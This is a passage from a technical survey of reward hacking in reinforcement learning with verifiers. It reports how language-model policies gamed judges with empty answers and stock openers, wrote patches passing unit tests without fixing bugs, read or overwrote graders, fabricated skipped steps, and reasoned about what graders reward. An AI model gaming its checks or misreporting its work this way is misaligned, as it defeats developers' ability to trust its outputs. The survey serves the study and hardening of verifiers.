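| Step generator (Juneja and colleagues) | One step of a correct solution | Acceptance of a wrong step | Verdicts on steps | Fluent mathematics with a mistake |
| TOMPA (Zhang and colleagues) | The whole response, passed through a fixed token mapping | The reward model's score | Scores only | Gibberish |

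## Training runs against learned verifiers

Only a training run can show whether a policy will start to write the wrongly rewarded answers that a search can find. Such closed-loop tests compare the training reward with an oracle reward. At every checkpoint, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training questions, had the current policy answer them, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. Every learned verifier makes ordinary mistakes, so the two rewards rarely match exactly, and the sign of hacking is a widening gap between them. A sample of this size detects an exploit only after it has spread, because an exploit used in one answer in a thousand would appear about once per checkpoint.

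The table lists five cases in which a policy found an exploit by itself.

| Source | Verifier | Check on true quality | What the policy came to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Reading the outputs | Reasoning openers |
| Huang and colleagues | Rule checker, then a fine-tuned 1.5B model | GPT-4o | A single symbol, or gibberish |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B as judge | Match with the reference answer | Mostly empty answers |
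| Tiwari and colleagues | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Elaborate wrong solutions |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen PRM, 7B | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | One sentence with no mathematics |

### Judges that see a reference answer

In the run that led Zhao and colleagues to the master keys, the average response fell below 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence from its reference copy surged. Both can be measured without an oracle, and both were quite different in a run that did not collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of the collapsed run, 94.26% of the outputs were "Thought Process:". In the fixed tests, the same judge accepted that phrase on 67% of the multi-subject questions. If the training questions were similar, the phrase would have earned more reward on average than honest attempts for any policy whose attempts passed less than about two-thirds of the time.

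Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their hybrid verifier, which combines rules with a small language model. With an off-the-shelf language model in the hybrid, the policy's best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers. On answers that the rules could not match, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with this more accurate verifier reached only 55.6%. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward from GPT-4o. Then the training reward surged, while the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Reward hacking also appeared on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions.

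Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the fine-tuned verifier failed in training, because the prompt template also changed. Huang and colleagues showed the question to their fine-tuned verifiers but not to the off-the-shelf ones, and seeing the question is one of the things that makes a judge accept contentless answers. The fixed test would not have predicted which verifier failed. On that test, the fine-tuned verifier accepted somewhat more single symbols than the off-the-shelf one (29.5% against 23.6%) but only half as much gibberish (10.6% against 20.8%), and the policy exploited both kinds of answer in training.

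A verifier's accuracy gives a rough idea of whether training will improve the policy or make it worse. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Yan and colleagues in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

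### Ten runs with the same settings

Li and colleagues found that the outcome of these runs varies with the random seed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and repeated the run with ten seeds. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. Five of the ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten collapsed on GSM8K.

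"Collapse" covers a wide range here, since 200 answers are only 2.5% of a run. The MATH runs averaged 655 false positives, but Gupta and Joshi report a median of 168, so a few runs must have produced most of them. In the bad runs, the policy mostly gave empty answers. Empty answers made up 11,594 of the 13,190 false positives across both datasets. Another 200 or so, all on GSM8K, resembled a system prompt and included the text "You are a helpful assistant".

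Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the same judge. Three runs on MATH gave 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and 85% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 52.5% for the small policy. They conclude that a stronger policy still exploits the judge, but less. The evidence that it does so less is thin. None of the three runs reached 200, but if the larger policy collapsed as often as the small one, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three runs collapsed. The median of 164 is also almost the same as the small policy's.

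It is also uncertain whether the larger policy exploited the judge at all. A judge will wrongly accept some real attempts at an answer. Even a version that Li and colleagues had hardened against attacks accepted an average of 42 wrong answers per run from the small policy. The counts for the 7B policy are higher, but Li and colleagues describe the contents of the false positives only for the small policy.

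### Process reward models and a policy that could solve almost nothing

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The policy wrote long, fluent solutions that were wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy converged on a single opening sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

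The flat accuracy is less informative than it looks because the policy started near zero. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a peak of 3–4% means about one solved problem. The low starting point is expected, since *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family solved 10% of these problems, or three of them. The policy's accuracy therefore had almost no room to fall, and it might not have risen even with a perfect verifier. An exact answer checker would have given zero to every answer in nearly every group throughout training, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. A run with such a checker would have been a useful comparison.

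The rise in reward is the better evidence. A process reward model (PRM) scores some wrong solutions above others, so the policy can increase its reward even when none of its solutions is right. Some of that increase could in principle reflect real partial progress, such as a better first half of a proof. Tiwari and colleagues tried to find out how much of it came from style.

### What the rephrasing test measures

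They took the solutions that the Skywork-trained policy wrote for AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and had a language model rephrase them without changing the mathematics. The mean score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 for the trained policy's after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared is therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

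Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to stylistic shortcuts and the other 57% to content. To isolate the effect of training, one would also have to rephrase the original policy's solutions, because rephrasing may lower any solution's score a little. If the original solutions fell from 0.246 to b, the corrected share would be

(0.169 − (0.246 − b)) / 0.395.

In the static tests, rephrasing lowered scores by 0.02 on average, which would reduce the share to 38%. However, those tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, while the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version. If the smaller PRM is more sensitive to wording and rephrasing lowered the original solutions' scores by 0.05, the share would be 30%.

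The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the policy learned some wording the PRM rewards. The rest of the gain, which remains after rewording, did not necessarily come from better reasoning, because rewording would also preserve the reward for a wrong solution that has an impressive structure or uses an irrelevant theorem in every step. Since accuracy hardly moved, nearly all of the gain could be hacking, and 43% is only the part that depends on phrasing.

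The policy also gained much more on the 30 problems it had trained on (about 0.7) than on unseen ones (0.395). It may have learned what the PRM rewards on those specific problems, but high scores may also be easier to get on one set than on the other.

### When the policy has something to lose

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found the same problem on an easier task in *VeriGate*. They used a PRM's score as the reward for whole solutions, and Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. This is much stronger evidence of harm than the AIME runs, because training on the PRM made the policy worse at a task it could already mostly do.

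A PRM does not always have this effect. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a generative PRM, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. Several versions of the reward failed, each in a different way.

In one version, the reward was the final verdict, with no restrictions on the response. The policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave the maximum score, and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

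Another version gave partial credit for sound steps. If the PRM marked k of n steps as correct and its final verdict was y (0 or 1), the reward was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

A rejected solution with three sound steps and one wrong one earns 0.30. If the policy splits the three sound steps into twelve, the same solution earns 0.37. The policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps. In a version that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put the entire solution into one step, which earned the full reward.

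The PRM's final verdict worked as a reward once a program also checked that each response had exactly one answer and nothing after it. A policy trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on exact answers. The lead is small (one problem on each of two AIME tests), but the benchmarks are scored against real answers, so the policy clearly did not just learn to fool the PRM. A run with coin-flip rewards stayed at its starting accuracy, so it is unlikely that just any reward would have produced the gain.

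These failures came mostly from other parts of the reward channel, such as how the reward combined step scores or which part of the response the PRM treated as the answer. The PRM apparently judged well-formed solutions well enough.

### Agents and open-ended tasks

There are fewer runs outside mathematics, but some show the same divergence. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* describes an agent that edits videos over many turns.

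The reward in that 2026 paper combined an outcome score for the finished video with a process score that a judge gave to each turn. After update 30, the process score kept rising while the outcome score fell. The agent ran out of turns before delivering a video in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on the outcome score alone. The first agent probably repeated actions that scored well until it had no turns left, which could happen even if the judge scored every turn correctly.

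Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge scored medical answers against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that use phone apps such as email and calendars. It requires fixed values, such as identifiers, to match exactly and uses a language-model judge only for free text. During training, an agent learned to overwhelm the judge with code-like strings. The exploit was confined to free text, because an identifier containing such a string would fail the exact match. The verifier now includes checks against hacking.

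### How a policy comes upon an exploit

Many of these exploits are very close to what the policy already wrote. Solutions often begin with "Thought process:" or "let's solve this problem step by step", so the policy only has to learn to stop after the opener, or before it in the case of an empty answer. This probably explains why different policies, trained against different verifiers, ended up producing nearly the same few words.

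GRPO may speed this up. The form that Rahman and colleagues use divides each answer's contribution by its length, so every token in an answer with advantage A and length L gets a weight of A/L. If a five-token opener and a 300-token solution have the same advantage, each token of the opener gets 60 times the weight. The same rule suppresses short answers faster when the verifier rejects them, so it favours short exploits only once they earn reward.

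Models differ in which exploits are close to their usual behavior. Gupta and Joshi report experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite the test program that scored it. Two of eight models learned to do so without prior fine-tuning on the exploit. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. Because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, their findings may not carry over to other model families, which may find different exploits or find them at different rates.

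How much reward a policy can get honestly also matters, as the condition e > m would suggest. Li and colleagues' small policy answered about 15% of its questions correctly, so even an unreliable exploit could yield more reward than trying to answer them. Wu and Tang saw policies try to overwrite an evaluator, fail, return to solving problems and later succeed in overwriting it. This happened most readily when honest reward was scarce.

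A stronger policy therefore gains less from simple exploits, because it earns more reward from honest answers, but it can also carry out exploits that a weaker one could not, such as appending a complete solved problem. Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited the off-the-shelf verifier, and weakness alone cannot explain this. The same starting model learned to output single symbols and gibberish when it trained against the fine-tuned verifier, and the off-the-shelf verifier accepted both in the fixed test. The difference in templates may have mattered, or the run may have ended before the policy found an exploit.

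It may also have been luck. Half of Li and colleagues' runs on MATH collapsed, even though the settings were identical. If a verifier causes collapse in 50% of runs, a single run has an even chance of showing no problem, and it takes five runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. At the 30% rate on GSM8K, it takes nine. Most of the other results in this section come from one or a few runs, so a run without hacking is weak evidence that the verifier is safe.

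### Policies that reason about their grader

In the runs described so far, the policy found exploits by sampling outputs that the verifier rewarded. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader is likely to accept. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

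To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at the expense of honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

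| Checkpoint | Documents favour completing the task | Documents favour honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected for illustration, a model found a grading script in its working directory and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

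This weakens the argument that a policy will only find exploits it would write by chance. Perplexity-based estimates count a string as practically unreachable if the policy rarely produces it. But if the policy first writes that the grader probably checks for a certain pattern, the pattern becomes a likely continuation. An exploit that random sampling would never produce could then appear on the first attempt, and ordinary training would reinforce it.

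Reasoning of this kind could also carry over between tasks. A policy that has learned to look for weaknesses in one verifier, rather than just to write a colon, may look for them in the next one. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

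The researchers supplied the model's beliefs about the grader, so the experiments do not show a model discovering a verifier's error during training. Chance is still the more plausible explanation for the runs described earlier, since a 0.5-billion-parameter policy can learn to return empty answers without reasoning about its grader. But nearly all closed-loop tests of learned verifiers use policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they may miss exploits that a model able to reason about its grader would find.

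### When the oracle is wrong too

A closed-loop test can detect only errors that the oracle does not share. Huang and colleagues checked their oracle, GPT-4o, against people on 1,000 ordinary answers and found close agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. This supports relying on GPT-4o to judge real attempts, but not contentless ones, since it also accepts some master keys. It evidently rejected the symbols and gibberish in their run, because otherwise the two rewards would not have diverged.

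Gupta and Joshi report a study by Liu and colleagues in which a policy did fool the oracle, a more trusted "gold" judge. Policies hacked judges that gave no written reasoning, whatever the judge's size. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the training reward agreed with the gold judge's scores, but the policy had learned to write answers that fooled both judges. Its answers also won 89.6% of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark that uses a language model as its judge.

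Exact checks can fail in other ways. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or matched it numerically. Under the substring rule, a response that listed every number from 1 to 100 would be correct for a reference of 84. The rule works well enough for empty answers, which do not contain the reference answer, and Li and colleagues use their accuracy figures only to compare conditions.

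An oracle that uses the same criteria as the verifier shares any fault in them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the strong judge's error rate in applying the rubric did not rise. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what made an answer good, and checking the verdicts against the same rubric would not have revealed this.

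## Audits of answer checkers, unit tests and agent graders

Most of the verifiers that these policies exploited were language models. Developers often prefer to reward a policy with a program, such as an answer checker or a test suite, because fixed rules seem hard to game. An audit tests that assumption by looking for wrong work that a checker already in use accepts and right work that it rejects. The auditor needs a separate way to judge correctness. Some auditors use a stronger model's labels, some rewrite a correct answer in a way that keeps it correct, and some run a reference solution alongside the suspect one.

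### Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics questions, using GPT-4o's labels as ground truth. All three had precision above 99%, but recall (the TPR) averaged 86% and fell to 78% on a harder question set. On general science questions, recall stayed below 60%.

If a policy is right 80% of the time, a verifier with 99% precision and 86% recall can have a false positive rate of up to 3.5%, which is still far below the rates of most language-model judges.

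Recall was also lower for stronger models. They solve harder questions, whose answers tend to be long expressions that can be written in many ways. Correct answers are therefore wrongly rejected on questions where they are already scarce, and when the only correct answer in a group is rejected, the policy learns nothing from that group. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A policy trained with such rejections finished at 51.82 points, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected them.

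Many of these errors have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, including some on deliberately wrong answers. A checker that rejects an equivalent rewrite has made a mistake, so this method needs no human labels. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, appears twice in the table because Xin tested it with two settings.

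| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes and timeouts (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

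A full stop or line break after the answer often caused a rejection. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, so readers can infer little about how a training run scored its answers from the library's name alone. The four rates aren't strictly comparable, since Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. They also don't estimate how many of a policy's answers a checker would reject, because policies don't produce all these variants equally often. A policy can also learn to leave out the full stop, much as the policies in the planted-error experiments learned to avoid English.

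The cascade has a more interesting fault in the other direction. It allows for rounding by accepting an answer a when

|a − a*| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |a*|,

where a* is the reference. If the reference is 84, the permitted error is 0.0084, and 85 fails. If the reference is 10,000, the permitted error is exactly 1, and 10,001 passes. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. The average, 16%, describes neither group. The margin also keeps growing with the reference: at one million it is 100, so 200 wrong whole numbers pass.

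Xin did not train a policy with a verifier that has this fault. A policy would probably gain little by exploiting it, because getting within 0.01% of the right answer is usually almost as hard as finding the answer itself. The planted verifier that lowered accuracy so much in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues had a tolerance of 10%, a thousand times wider. The fault might matter more for counting problems with enormous answers, where a good approximation could earn the same reward as the exact count.

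### Unit tests and the patches that pass them

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) feeds a verifier many generated inputs to find faults before any training. For code, it warns in particular about checkers that run only visible tests or treat printed output as evidence of correctness.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes real bugs and each fix is checked with the project's own tests. A language model acting as the attacker wrote patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. An early version of the audit reported success on 14 tasks, or about 28.5%, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. But on three of those tasks the attacker had written the correct fix. Rajan found this by comparing each passing patch with the reference patch, first as text and then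 by running both on the same inputs. Excluding those three left 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

A stronger attacker more than doubled the rate. The last column of the table counts only tasks where the patch failed on an input that the bug report describes. This criterion is stricter because a patch can differ from the reference on other inputs and still be a valid fix.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference | Differs on a case in the bug report |
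|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The setting in the last row is closest to reinforcement learning, because a policy in training does not see the reference patch either. All 49 tasks come from two Python projects, so none of these rates represents SWE-bench as a whole. Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

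These attackers had instructions to cheat. Rajan examined what tests reward without such instructions, using recorded runs that developers had kept for fine-tuning coding models because each run's patch passed the tests. In one collection, 19.4% of 873 patches behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the bug report. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. The share of wrong fixes was 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a third. Some wrong fixes checked for the exact input used in the test and handled only that input. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second model judged noticeably more of the cases in the first collection to be wrong.

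The measured rate of wrong passes depends heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from 2026, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from leading models (0.9%), after setting aside tasks with known faults. Confirmation required a visible difference on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark, using different runs and a looser rule. It wrote new tests for requirements that a patch might violate and kept those that the reference solution passed. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between these two figures.

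Test suites also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit from February 2026 in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Tests written by language models seem especially prone to this error. Of 105 new tests that a model wrote to catch bad patches, 61.9% rejected the reference patch.

Careful manual repair reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker still found incorrect patches that passed for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

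Attacks can miss faults that a much simpler method finds. On a set of scientific tasks, an attacking agent with an hour per task failed to fool any of 61 graders. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling or shuffling them, and ran them through the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Corrupted outputs reveal which parts of an answer a grader doesn't check, while an attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward.

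### Graders of agents

Agents that work in a command line produce files, settings and running programs, and the grader has to infer from these whether the agent did the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 such tasks from five benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass without solving the task and did not show them the grader's code. A language-model judge then separated real solutions from exploits and confirmed at least one exploit in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, which many developers use to compare models, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge, so probably at most a few percent of the 409 are wrong.

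Most of the faults they describe come from checking for a sign of success instead of success itself. A grader may look for a required phrase in a settings file without testing whether the setting takes effect, or confirm that two files match without checking that one is an independent copy. One task had three unrelated exploits, so fixing one would have left the other two.

Access to the grader's code makes an attack much easier. Zeng and colleagues measured how often three newer models succeeded against the original graders on 102 selected Terminal Bench tasks.

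| Model | Attempts that succeed without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% |

The models differ by a factor of three when they have to guess what the grader checks, but by much less when they can read its code. A policy in training normally starts without that code, but over many thousands of attempts it can learn some of the same information from its rewards. An agent that can explore its environment may also find the grader.

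An agent that could exploit its grader may not do so when simply asked to do the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompts did not mention cheating. Logs recorded whether a model read the grader's private files, altered the measurement, or invented the output of a step it had skipped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did none of these, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did at least one in 13.9% of cases.

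Some of these exploits end in a correct answer, for example when a model copies the solution from a file left in its workspace, so the exploit rate is not a false positive rate. A verifier that checks only the final output would correctly accept the copied solution, but training would still reinforce the copying.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, which exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Every model exploited harder versions of the tasks more often, up to 22.3% for R1-Zero, although the opportunities to cheat were the same. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard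 ones. This increase in exploits on harder tasks resembles what the condition e > m predicts for training.

The smallest exploit rates in this benchmark are hard to reconcile with its sample size. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family, with six steps each, plus 35 task chains per model. One exploit in 95 observations would be a rate of about 1%, yet several models have rates between 0.3% and 0.8% within one family. The large differences between models are much more reliable than the ranking of models near zero.

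*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Prompting the agents to care about valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. The planted shortcuts probably explain much of the large difference from Thaman's figures, though the models also differ.

Exploit rates vary widely between models on the same tasks, from 0% to 13.9% in Thaman's results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December 2026 report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An exploit rate therefore depends on both the model and the grader. A developer who tested a grader only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could conclude that it was sound, then use it to train a model that exploits it as readily as DeepSeek-R1-Zero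 would.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is about as strict as a verifier can be, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of formal problems, including their later versions, for statements that do not match the intended mathematics. Programs that search for typical mistakes produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these findings, the programs also proved the fault, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

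The larger number counts findings rather than broken problems. Many are warnings that need human review, and the same fault can appear in several copies of one collection.

Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 because natural numbers can't be negative, so the statement "a − b + b = a" is false, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. Division by zero also returns 0 instead of an error. In other cases the original problem was already wrong. One problem gives a formula for all whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but two variables are swapped, so the formula fails for the solution x = 0, y = 1.

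A false statement has no proof, so every attempt at it scores zero and a policy learns nothing from it. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a policy can earn full reward by proving the contradiction without solving the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in an earlier version of one collection. A translation can also drop the harder half of a problem, for example by asking for a proof of an inequality but not for the cases where the two sides are equal.

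Even experts can find it hard to judge whether a statement is faithful. One of the paper's main examples is a theorem about linear maps whose formal version omits the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The paper calls that condition essential, but the more general formal version is still provable, because every subspace has a complement under the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses.

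The software around the proof checker can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean made some proofs appear to succeed although the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, had never accepted them. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### A shortcut that spread and a leak that did not

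Two studies that trained models with faulty verifier programs seem to reach opposite conclusions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about toy trains. The model sees a set of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing those trains and their labels.

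To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 nano relied on lists in 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 in one. The models they classed as not trained by RLVR never used lists, though that classification is presumed for closed models. GPT-5 mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort and more than 80 across 1,000 puzzles at high effort.

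They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the version that renames the objects. With the original verifier, reward and true quality rose together until about step 250. After that, reward kept rising while true quality levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

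The other study, whose outcome Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested the effect of leaky unit tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main analyses and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 small Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version with five seeds for 400 steps per seed.

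The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points below those trained with the larger test set, with a 90% interval from 0.74 below to 0.42 above. Both groups improved on the starting model. The new tasks were scored with the larger test set, which if anything favours the policies trained on tests of that kind, so the small gap is fairly convincing for models of this size. Two other model families also received substantial reward for wrong programs.

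Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This small audit predicted which tasks would give false reward in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it could not predict whether the false reward would do any harm. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from the first model family that were rewarded in training but failed the larger set. About half were wrong, and much of the rest failed because of faults in the larger set itself.

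| | Train puzzles | Leaky Python tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier misses | Whether the answer is a general rule | Bugs that three or so tests don't expose |
| What earns false reward | The same trick on every puzzle | A particular wrong program on a particular task |
| False reward during training | Grew from about step 250 | Present from the start, did not grow |
| True performance | Levelled off | Rose about as much as with better tests |

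This is most likely because listing labels earns reward on every puzzle, whereas no single strategy exploits all the leaky tests. A wrong program that passes one task's tests usually fails the next task's, so a policy would have to learn a different one for each task. Li, Pandey and Chen produced the same contrast in their multiplication questions by comparing wrong strings shared across questions with wrong strings specific to each question.

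The exploits also differ in how much of the task they let the model skip. Listing labels lets it skip finding a rule, which saves more work on harder puzzles. Most of the wrong Python programs were real attempts at the task that contained a bug, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. Reinforcing them still teaches the policy to write plausible programs, much as the policy rewarded for "Certainly" kept learning arithmetic.

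In both studies the reward overstated true performance, but true performance did not collapse. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference, since Zhang's false reward had not grown after 800 steps either. Model size might explain it, because the Python policies were much smaller than the Olmo model and may have been too weak to find a more general exploit. Helff and colleagues describe only one run per verifier, so it is unclear how often the shortcut would appear.

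Leaky tests could become more dangerous as coding agents get stronger. An agent that can work out which inputs the tests use can write code that handles only those inputs, and it can reuse this trick from task to task. Rajan found patches that did this among the rewarded runs that developers had used as training data. If a policy learned the trick, weak test suites would have the same fault as the train puzzles, and Zhang's reassuring result would no longer apply.

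## Discriminative and generative verifiers compared

Developers need a learned verifier for tasks that no answer checker or test suite can score. Huang and colleagues advise them to prefer discriminative verifiers, which give their verdict directly, over generative ones. The discriminative verifiers in their tests resisted attack better than nearly all the others. But some verifiers that answer just as directly are among the easiest to fool, so the difference in robustness probably comes from the verifier's training and prompt rather than the form of its output.

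### What the two labels mix together

"Discriminative" and "generative" describe how a verifier produces its verdict. Verifiers also differ in what they were trained to do and in whether their input includes the question and a reference answer. These properties can occur in almost any combination.

| Verifier | How the verdict comes out | Training for verification | Sees the question | Sees a reference |
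|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scalar reward model | A number from a trained output layer | Preference pairs | Yes | No |
| xVerify | A direct verdict | Labelled answers | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B in the tests by Zhao and colleagues | One word | None | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B in the tests by Huang and colleagues | Text, with room to reason first | None | No | Yes |
| General-Verifier | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
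| Omni-Judge | A short report that includes the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that replies in one word is very close to a classifier. At its last layer, a language model turns the prompt into a vector h, and it scores each possible next word by multiplying h with a weight vector for that word. Li and colleagues write the choice between "No" and "Yes" as

F = (w_No − w_Yes)·h + b,

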